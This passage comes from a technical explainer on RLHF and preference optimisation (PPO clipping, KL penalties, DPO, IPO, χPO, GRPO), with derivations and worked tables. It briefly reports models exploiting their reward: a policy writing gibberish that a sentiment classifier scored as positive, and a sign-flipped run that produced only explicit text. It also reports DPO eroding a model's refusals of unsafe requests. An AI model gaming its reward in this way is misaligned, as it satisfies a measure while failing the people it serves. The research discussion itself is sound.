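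The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 10% to 13%, a ratio of 1.3, or fallen from 10% to 7%, a ratio of 0.7:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient from this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
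| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

When the advantage is positive, the gradient is zero once the ratio passes 1.2, because the smaller term is then a constant. When the advantage is negative, a ratio of 1.3 means that a bad token has become more likely, so the gradient pushes its probability back down. The gradient becomes zero only when the ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum therefore removes the incentive to move the ratio too far in the direction that improves the objective, while still letting the update correct a mistake.

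Clipping doesn't strictly cap the ratio, because a single step can overshoot the limit and updates for other tokens can change this token's ratio through their shared parameters. Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. The policies were tiny networks with two layers of 64 units, so the result supports clipping but doesn't show that 0.2 is the right limit for a language model.

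### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping places almost no limit on how much the policy changes over a whole run, because it compares the policy with the sampling policy, which training replaces after every batch. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each of 20 batches, no single rise exceeds the clip limit, but the token ends up 38 times as likely as at the start. Huang and colleagues' runs had nearly 2,000 batches.

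The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference policy, so changes from successive updates add up. If a token has become 38 times as likely, its log-ratio is 3.65, and the penalty subtracts β times that amount from the reward each time the policy generates the token. But the penalty does little to stop a single destructive update, because the program calculates it from the batch before making the update.

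PPO's clipping and RLHF's KL penalty are easy to confuse because Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping. Their penalty measured divergence from the sampling policy, so it was another way to limit each update (a trust region). It did worse than clipping on the robot tasks, with a best average score of 0.74. That result doesn't show whether a penalty against a fixed reference is useful.

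### Where the KL penalty came from

The penalty against a fixed pretrained model came from work on music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network to predict the next note in real melodies. It repeated notes far too often, so they trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. They knew that the rules were an incomplete account of good music, and wanted to keep what the network had learned from real songs. They kept a frozen copy of it and maximised

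$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Multiplying by c gives the penalised objective with β = c. They borrowed this objective from KL control, a branch of control theory. They optimised it with variants of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, rather than with PPO.

They also trained a network on the music rules alone. By the end, the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. The network had 38 possible actions, so by the original model's probabilities its melodies were close to random. The networks that stayed tied to the frozen copy scored higher on this measure. Excessively repeated passages contained 63% of the notes in the original network's melodies but almost none in the new melodies, which listeners also preferred.

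Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to language models and combined it with PPO. They used it partly to encourage varied outputs and to keep the policy near text that the reward model can judge. Their third reason was that the penalty was part of the task definition in story continuation, where annotators judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. When they trained a policy to maximise a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty, the policy wrote strings of disconnected words that the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

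Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. That is why, in some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used the controller mentioned earlier. If $D_t$ is the measured divergence from the reference policy and $D^*$ is the target, the rule after each batch is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \min\!\Big(0.2,\; \max\!\Big(-0.2,\; \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\Big)\Big)$$

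The target KL divergence was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. With a target of 6, a measured divergence of 9 gives a relative error of 0.5. The rule caps this error at 0.2, so β rises by only 2%. A divergence of 5.4 gives an error of −0.1, and β falls by 1%. Even at the fastest rate, β takes about 35 adjustments to double, so the controller can correct slow drift but not a sudden jump.

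Ziegler and colleagues also compared PPO with the KL-optimal policy, whose reward they estimated by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. After two million sampled continuations, PPO on a model with 124 million parameters achieved clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap, so a run that stops early can end with less reward than its KL divergence allows.

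### InstructGPT's pretraining term

The KL penalty did not preserve everything that the original model could do. InstructGPT's developers found that after PPO, their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and on translation. They called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text to the objective:

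$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the new term. This reduced the regressions on every benchmark they examined, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Annotators' preferences hardly changed.

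The InstructGPT paper reports that increasing β instead of adding the pretraining term lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It barely constrains how the model behaves on other kinds of text, whereas the pretraining term trains the model on such text directly. In effect, the developers brought imitation back into the reward stage to protect abilities that the reward did not measure.

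### Why the method is hard to run

Training has to coordinate four networks, updating two of them, and usually keeps them all in memory. Sharing parameters would help, but Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine the policy and the reward model without success. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy, and the shared network couldn't learn the policy task without neglecting or overfitting the reward task. InstructGPT's developers used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models could be unstable in training, which made them less suitable as a starting point for the value model.

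The value model is hard to train because it makes a prediction at every token but, apart from the small KL terms, receives only one score, at the end. Developers commonly initialise it as a copy of the reward model so that it starts with some information about quality. But the reward model learned to give meaningful outputs only at the end token. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs before the end were almost always negative. In one summary they print, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. A value model that starts this way initially predicts a bad outcome for nearly every unfinished response.

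Small implementation choices also matter, and Huang and colleagues list more than 20. Three examples show how easily a run can go wrong:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gives the same token a different probability on each pass. The PPO ratio is then not 1 even before the first update, and the KL estimate is unreliable.
- Programs pad short responses to a common length. If the padding token is also the end token, SFT ignores both, and the model may never learn to stop.
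- Rescaling the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation is optional, but it made the trained models write shorter summaries.

With these details in place, GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1B runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats despite the penalty, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

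Bugs can be worse than instability. Ziegler and colleagues once accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while being optimised for the lowest possible ratings. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

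### Repairs for long reasoning

Summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments have at most 53 tokens, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. At λ = 0.95, an error at the end of a 53-token response has a weight of about 7% at the first token. Over 1,000 tokens, that weight falls to about 10⁻²², so the final result has practically no direct effect on the early predictions.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance traced PPO's failures on long reasoning to this decay and to starting the value model from a reward model. Their method, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), first trains the value model alone, on responses from a fixed policy and the rewards they earned. It then uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets, so that the final reward reaches every token undiminished, but keeps λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages to limit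 noise.

VAPO, a 2025 method from an overlapping ByteDance team, keeps both changes and adjusts the policy's λ to the length ℓ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$$

This gives a λ of 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The GAE weights add up to roughly 1/(1 − λ), so each token's advantage draws on about the next 5% of the response, whatever its length.

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reportedly scored about 60 on the 2024 AIME problems when trained using VAPO with a verifier as the reward, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. VAPO also includes several changes unrelated to the value model, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better value learning. But removing only the initial training of the value model lowered the score to 11, which is strong evidence that a badly initialised value model was a large part of PPO's problem on long responses.

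## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model, and what becomes of the KL penalty?

PPO needs a reward model, a value model and a steady supply of new samples to approach the KL-optimal policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for that policy to replace these with supervised training on pairs of responses. Its loss contains β and the reference policy, but training never measures how far the trained policy has drifted from the reference.

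### Deriving the loss

The formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the earlier example with three responses, the log-ratios at β = 1 are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Adding log Z, which is 0.68, to each recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

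The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β log Z that they share cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. DPO puts the policy it is training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues call β times a response's log-ratio its implicit reward:

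$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the KL-optimal policy. Every policy is also KL-optimal for its own implicit reward, so DPO fits a reward model and finds its KL-optimal policy in the same step.

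Training only requires calculating the probabilities of two stored responses under two models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference if it also wrote the responses. If that model isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference, so that the reference more closely resembles the source of the data.

### What an update does

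The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the policy toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the σ term is the probability given to the wrong choice. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a σ term of 0.5. Once the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, the σ term is 0.12, and training concentrates on other pairs. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

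### Both responses can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Very different changes to the policy can therefore reduce it by the same amount, as this table shows for β = 0.1:

| Change in log-probability of chosen response | Change for rejected response | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +3 | −3 | 6 | 0.437 |
| −2 | −8 | 6 | 0.437 |
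| −20 | −26 | 6 | 0.437 |

In the third row, the chosen response is only about a seventh as likely as before. Suppose the reference policy answers the train question with "17:25" half the time, "17:15" 40% of the time and something else 10% of the time. After changes of −2 and −8, "17:25" has a probability of 7% and "17:15" almost none, so other answers make up 93%. The loss is the same whether those answers are mostly "5:25 pm", which may be harmless, or mostly "18:25".

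Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement". To test whether it occurs only with long responses or large datasets, they used DPO in each run to train a model on a single prompt, which asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

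| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other ways of writing "yes", which does no harm.

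In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per response, DPO would make the chosen response more likely by raising its score and lowering the rejected response's. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters. The network turns the text so far into an internal vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

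Suppose the token vectors have two components, one for agreement and one for plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1). Moving the internal vector in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 2. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" points toward agreement. In real models, token vectors have thousands of components and also change during training, but Razin and colleagues derive the same mechanism in general.

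For longer responses, they found that displacement depends on how similar the model's internal vectors are for the two responses. They measured this similarity as $s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. This score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in two standard preference datasets, while other similarity measures did not.

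The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop.

The chosen response's probability can also fall while the policy improves. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a small example in which the best response never appears in the dataset. Adapted to the train question, the example starts with a reference policy that gives equal probability to a bare time, a line of working and a full explanation. Annotators compare only the first two and prefer the working. If the policy has a single parameter for the amount of explanation, training raises it, and the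 probabilities might move from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. The chosen response becomes less likely because the policy has extrapolated to the full explanation. If annotators would have preferred the full explanation, the policy has improved.

*AIPO* (2024), which introduces a method for repeated preference training, reports that the model kept improving while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. To judge a run, a developer therefore needs to look at what the policy now writes, as well as the loss and the probabilities of the stored responses.

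### Adding a likelihood term

The obvious remedy is to add some SFT on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and α is the weight of the new term. As Lambert explains, this keeps the chosen text likely in absolute terms instead of just relative to the rejected text.

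With β = 0.1, α = 1 and a chosen response of 100 tokens, the DPO loss initially has a gradient of magnitude 0.05 with respect to the chosen response's log-probability, and the new likelihood term adds 0.01. Once the difference in log-ratios reaches 6, the DPO part has dropped to 0.035, while the likelihood term still adds 0.01. The likelihood term therefore matters relatively more as training goes on, but the chosen response's log-probability can still fall.

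Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, so an answer checker determined the preferences. All the methods below started from that model.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
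| DPO | 61.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely during training. With the extra likelihood term they became more likely, and the gap to the rejected solutions still widened. SFT alone made the rejected solutions more likely too, because correct and incorrect solutions to a problem share so much text. Starting DPO from the SFT model didn't help (60.3%), so the likelihood term has to be part of DPO training.

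Adding an SFT term seems to suit mathematics, where a correct solution is worth repeating almost word for word. It is less reliable in other settings. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with similar responses worked better.

### Why β no longer guarantees closeness

In RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model on responses the policy generates, while DPO uses β to convert log-ratios on stored responses into implicit rewards. These two roles agree at the exact optimum if the comparisons cover every possible response, but no dataset covers them all.

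Suppose annotators compare only the bare time and the line of working, and 73% prefer the working. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy produces the working 0.78 times as often as the bare time. The KL-optimal policy from the earlier example has this ratio and puts 63% of its probability on these two responses. A policy that puts only 0.1% on them, in the same ratio, has the same DPO loss.

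Suppose the only other possible response is gibberish that the reference writes one time in a million. The second policy would write it 99.9% of the time and have a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats. PPO would sample the gibberish and subtract 13.8β from its reward each time. DPO never samples, so its loss would not change.

Song and colleagues analyse this in terms of coverage, or how well the dataset represents the responses a policy might write. Global coverage means that, for some fixed number C, no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference's responses. Without global coverage, DPO can fit the rewards well on those responses and still have an infinite KL divergence.

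For RLHF, they prove a bound. If all the learned rewards lie between −R and R, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The reference policy has zero KL penalty, so the optimised policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most 2R. RLHF therefore needs coverage only of policies whose KL penalty is at most 2R.

The divergence can be infinite only if the reference gives some responses zero probability, which language models rarely do. In practice, C can instead be extremely large. RLHF's bound can also be loose. At R = 1 and β = 0.1 it allows a divergence of 20 nats, and Song and colleagues point out that even a modest KL divergence permits a huge increase in the probability of some rare response.

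Their experiments suggest that the missing samples matter in practice. HyPO, their hybrid method, keeps the DPO loss but also samples from the current policy to estimate and penalise its KL divergence. Nobody has to label these samples. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
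| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The KL divergence fell by a quarter to two-fifths, and stayed lower when both methods trained for five passes over the data. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's. That fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that online training kept an advantage when both methods used the same regulariser.

Swamy and colleagues' proof that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy assumes that both methods can represent the same reward functions. Song and colleagues drop this assumption, so these results don't contradict the proof. They argue that developers can easily clip or normalise an explicit reward, whereas an implicit reward has no natural limit.

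*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods share an optimum only under an implicit assumption, and that RLHF's best policy does not minimise the DPO loss when the assumption fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers preferences that deviate from the assumed model by a small amount γ. It claims that DPO's loss of reward is then at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². If γ is 0.08, for example, γ² is 0.0064. The RLHF bound requires a sufficiently large reward model, and the paper doesn't conclude that RLHF is always preferable.

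### When annotators always agree

β can lose its effect even on responses in the dataset. If 75% of annotators prefer one response to another, the DPO loss is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is ln 3/β, or 11 at β = 0.1. A larger β makes this smaller, as it should. But if everyone prefers the same response, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite difference in reward, and the policy that minimises the loss never writes the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

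This is common because most datasets have one label per pair. A single label looks unanimous even if a quarter of people would have disagreed. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.127 at a difference of 20 to 0.007 at 50, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. Raising β to 1 reduces the difference needed for a loss of 0.007 from 50 to 5, which slows the drift but doesn't set a limit.

Azar and colleagues identified this problem in 2023. By their account, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relates it, a separately trained reward model is itself a source of regularisation, and DPO removes it. Their remedy was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of being preferred instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. Since a probability can't exceed one, the KL penalty always has a finite quantity to balance. If d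 is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1 the target difference is 5, and training reduces the difference if the policy overshoots it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

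But IPO only constrains the difference between the two changes. The changes of −2 and −8 are close to ideal for it, with a loss of 1 compared with 25 at the start. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses but not how close the policy stays to the reference. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too, and Song and colleagues' result about infinite KL divergence also applies to it.

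IPO's fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that IPO ranks a pair correctly only if the target exceeds any initial preference for the wrong response. If the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one, a policy that exactly reaches the target of 5 still favours the rejected response by 3. The optimum also depends on which responses the annotators saw, because IPO measures how often a response beats the alternatives in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence.

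### A steeper penalty

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response 1,000 times as likely adds a penalty of only 6.9β each time the policy generates it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in an estimated reward. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself and is about 1,000β for the same change.

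In the DPO loss, this changes one function. With z as the probability ratio between policy and reference, their method, χPO, replaces log z with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can then raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 11 and 22,000. χPO also clips the difference inside the loss.

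Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. With 100 comparisons, the reference policy's probabilities are as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears among the 200 sampled responses. In that case, the data can't show which of the two is good, and the estimated rewards may rank them in the wrong order, as they do here. At β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy for the estimated rewards gives the bad response 60% of the time and has a true average reward of 0.20, below the reference's 0.26. The policy with the added chi-squared penalty gives the bad response 3% of the time and has a true average reward of 0.47, close to the 0.5 from always giving the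 safe response.

Choosing β = 0.2 would raise the KL-optimal policy's score to 0.42, so careful tuning recovers most of the loss in this small case. χPO's guarantee is about what happens as data accumulates. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference covers the good policy it is compared with. DPO's requirement depends on the worst-covered policy it could choose. In a related construction, they prove that neither changing β nor adding an SFT term fixes DPO.

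The four-response example also produces likelihood displacement. The KL-optimal policy lowers the safe response from 50% to 40% and the poor one from 49% to 0.3%, so every response in the dataset becomes less likely. The chi-squared version raises the safe response to 93%.

χPO's guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the right answer and that the reference policy generated the comparisons. Developers who download a preference dataset often don't know what generated it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) constructs a case of this kind in which DPO and χPO both fail. It proposes training an ensemble, which can show where the data leaves the reward uncertain without relying on the reference for that information.

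### Methods that use the reference differently

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) keeps the reference policy but doesn't need pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that each response only needs a label as desirable or undesirable, and that the loss borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses. KTO compares a response's log-ratio with a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's average KL divergence from the reference. Training does not directly reduce this estimate.

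SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains the model to make the chosen response's average higher by a set margin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives one reason to drop the reference, which is that DPO's implicit reward is badly calibrated for responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. But because SimPO's loss has no term for the original model, a developer has to limit drift from it by other means, such as a low learning rate or a short training run.

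### Training on new responses

The most direct fix for poor coverage is to collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes online DPO as sampling new pairs from the current policy during training and ranking them with a reward model. Iterative DPO works in rounds, generating a full set of pairs, training on them, and repeating with the new model. If the policy drifts toward gibberish, the gibberish appears in the next pairs and the reward model can reject it.

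This brings back a separate judge, which DPO was meant to avoid. The implicit reward could in principle replace it, but *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that an explicit preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly attributes RLHF's advantage under distribution shift to the reward model's ability to generalise to new responses. Online DPO still needs no value model.

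Pang and colleagues used an answer checker to judge responses. Their first round of DPO with the likelihood term reached 73.1% on GSM8K, and three more rounds reached 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Training once on twice as many pairs from the original model gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from using the updated model. The gains then shrank quickly, perhaps because every round used the same roughly 7,500 problems.

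*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, reports that generating new responses takes substantial resources and that poor responses can make training unstable. Developers can use fewer resources by keeping the fixed dataset but giving less weight to responses that the current policy would be unlikely to write. This reduces the mismatch between the dataset and the policy, though it can't add responses that the dataset lacks.

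Researchers still use the iterative version for new problems. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model with Pang and colleagues' loss over several rounds of new preference pairs and reports better results than with plain DPO. One extra round teaches the model to address the user as an assistant instead of speaking as someone involved in the user's situation.

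Iteration also changes the meaning of β if the reference changes between rounds. Pang and colleagues used the previous round's model as the reference each time, so β limited the drift per round, not the total. If each round exactly reached the KL-optimal policy for the same reward, it would multiply the previous round's probabilities by exp(r/β) and then rescale them. Four rounds at β = 0.1 would then give the same policy as one round at β = 0.025 with the original reference.

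## How do GRPO and its relatives learn from a verifier without a value model?

DPO avoids PPO's value model by giving up sampling during training. Another family of methods keeps the sampling and uses it to replace the value model. The value model mainly supplies a baseline, which a developer can also estimate by having the policy answer the same prompt several times and averaging the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) both work this way. (REINFORCE is the traditional name for the basic policy gradient.)

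### One group of eight

Suppose the policy answers the train question eight times. Two responses end in 17:25 and earn 1, and the other six earn 0, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts the average $\bar r$ from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which measures how much the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

In this group, σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. RLOO instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other seven. This baseline is 1/7 for a correct response, because one of the other seven is correct, and 2/7 for a wrong one.

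| Method | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean only | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Lambert explains that RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of the baseline so that the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored, which keeps the update exactly unbiased. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the full mean of G responses gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G. Here that factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. So the important difference between these advantages is GRPO's division by σ.

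If the eight responses are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) brought RLOO to RLHF, crediting the method to Kool and colleagues (2019). They argue that PPO's machinery suits policies that start from random parameters, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. They therefore treat the whole response as one action. With reward models trained on summaries and dialogue, RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model they tried.

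### The full objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. For each prompt x, the sampling policy writes G responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$. The token at position t of response $i$ contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i,\;\rho_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping come from PPO. Every token in a response has the same advantage $A_i$. The last term estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy at one token. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response and then over the group, so training maximises

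$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\bar L_1 + \dots + \bar L_G}{G}\right], \qquad \bar L_i = \frac{L_{i,1} + \dots + L_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$.

PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, separate from the advantage, so the group's average and standard deviation depend only on the rewards. Suppose GRPO subtracted the penalty from the reward before normalising, and all eight responses in a group were correct, but four had a penalty of 0.01 and four a penalty of 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation σ would turn this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, similar in size to the ones that separate right answers from wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a penalty inside the normalised reward changes the objective in unintended ways.

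*DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses per question and β = 0.04. It made only one update per batch, so the policy being updated was identical to the sampling policy and clipping had no effect. The model improved on every benchmark tested, including those its training questions did not cover.

### Where the name RLVR comes from

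The rewards in that run came from a reward model. GRPO needs only a number for each response. Comparing responses within a group suits reward models because subtracting the group average removes the arbitrary constant in their scores for each prompt. But dividing by σ magnifies small differences in score, which may just be the reward model's errors.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the Tülu 3 recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its developers kept the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Their prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check. They trained with PPO and started the value model from a reward model. RLVR therefore describes where the reward comes from, and GRPO describes how to turn rewards into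 advantages. Developers have used all four combinations:

| | Reward model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
| Group baseline | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1 |

### Dividing by the standard deviation

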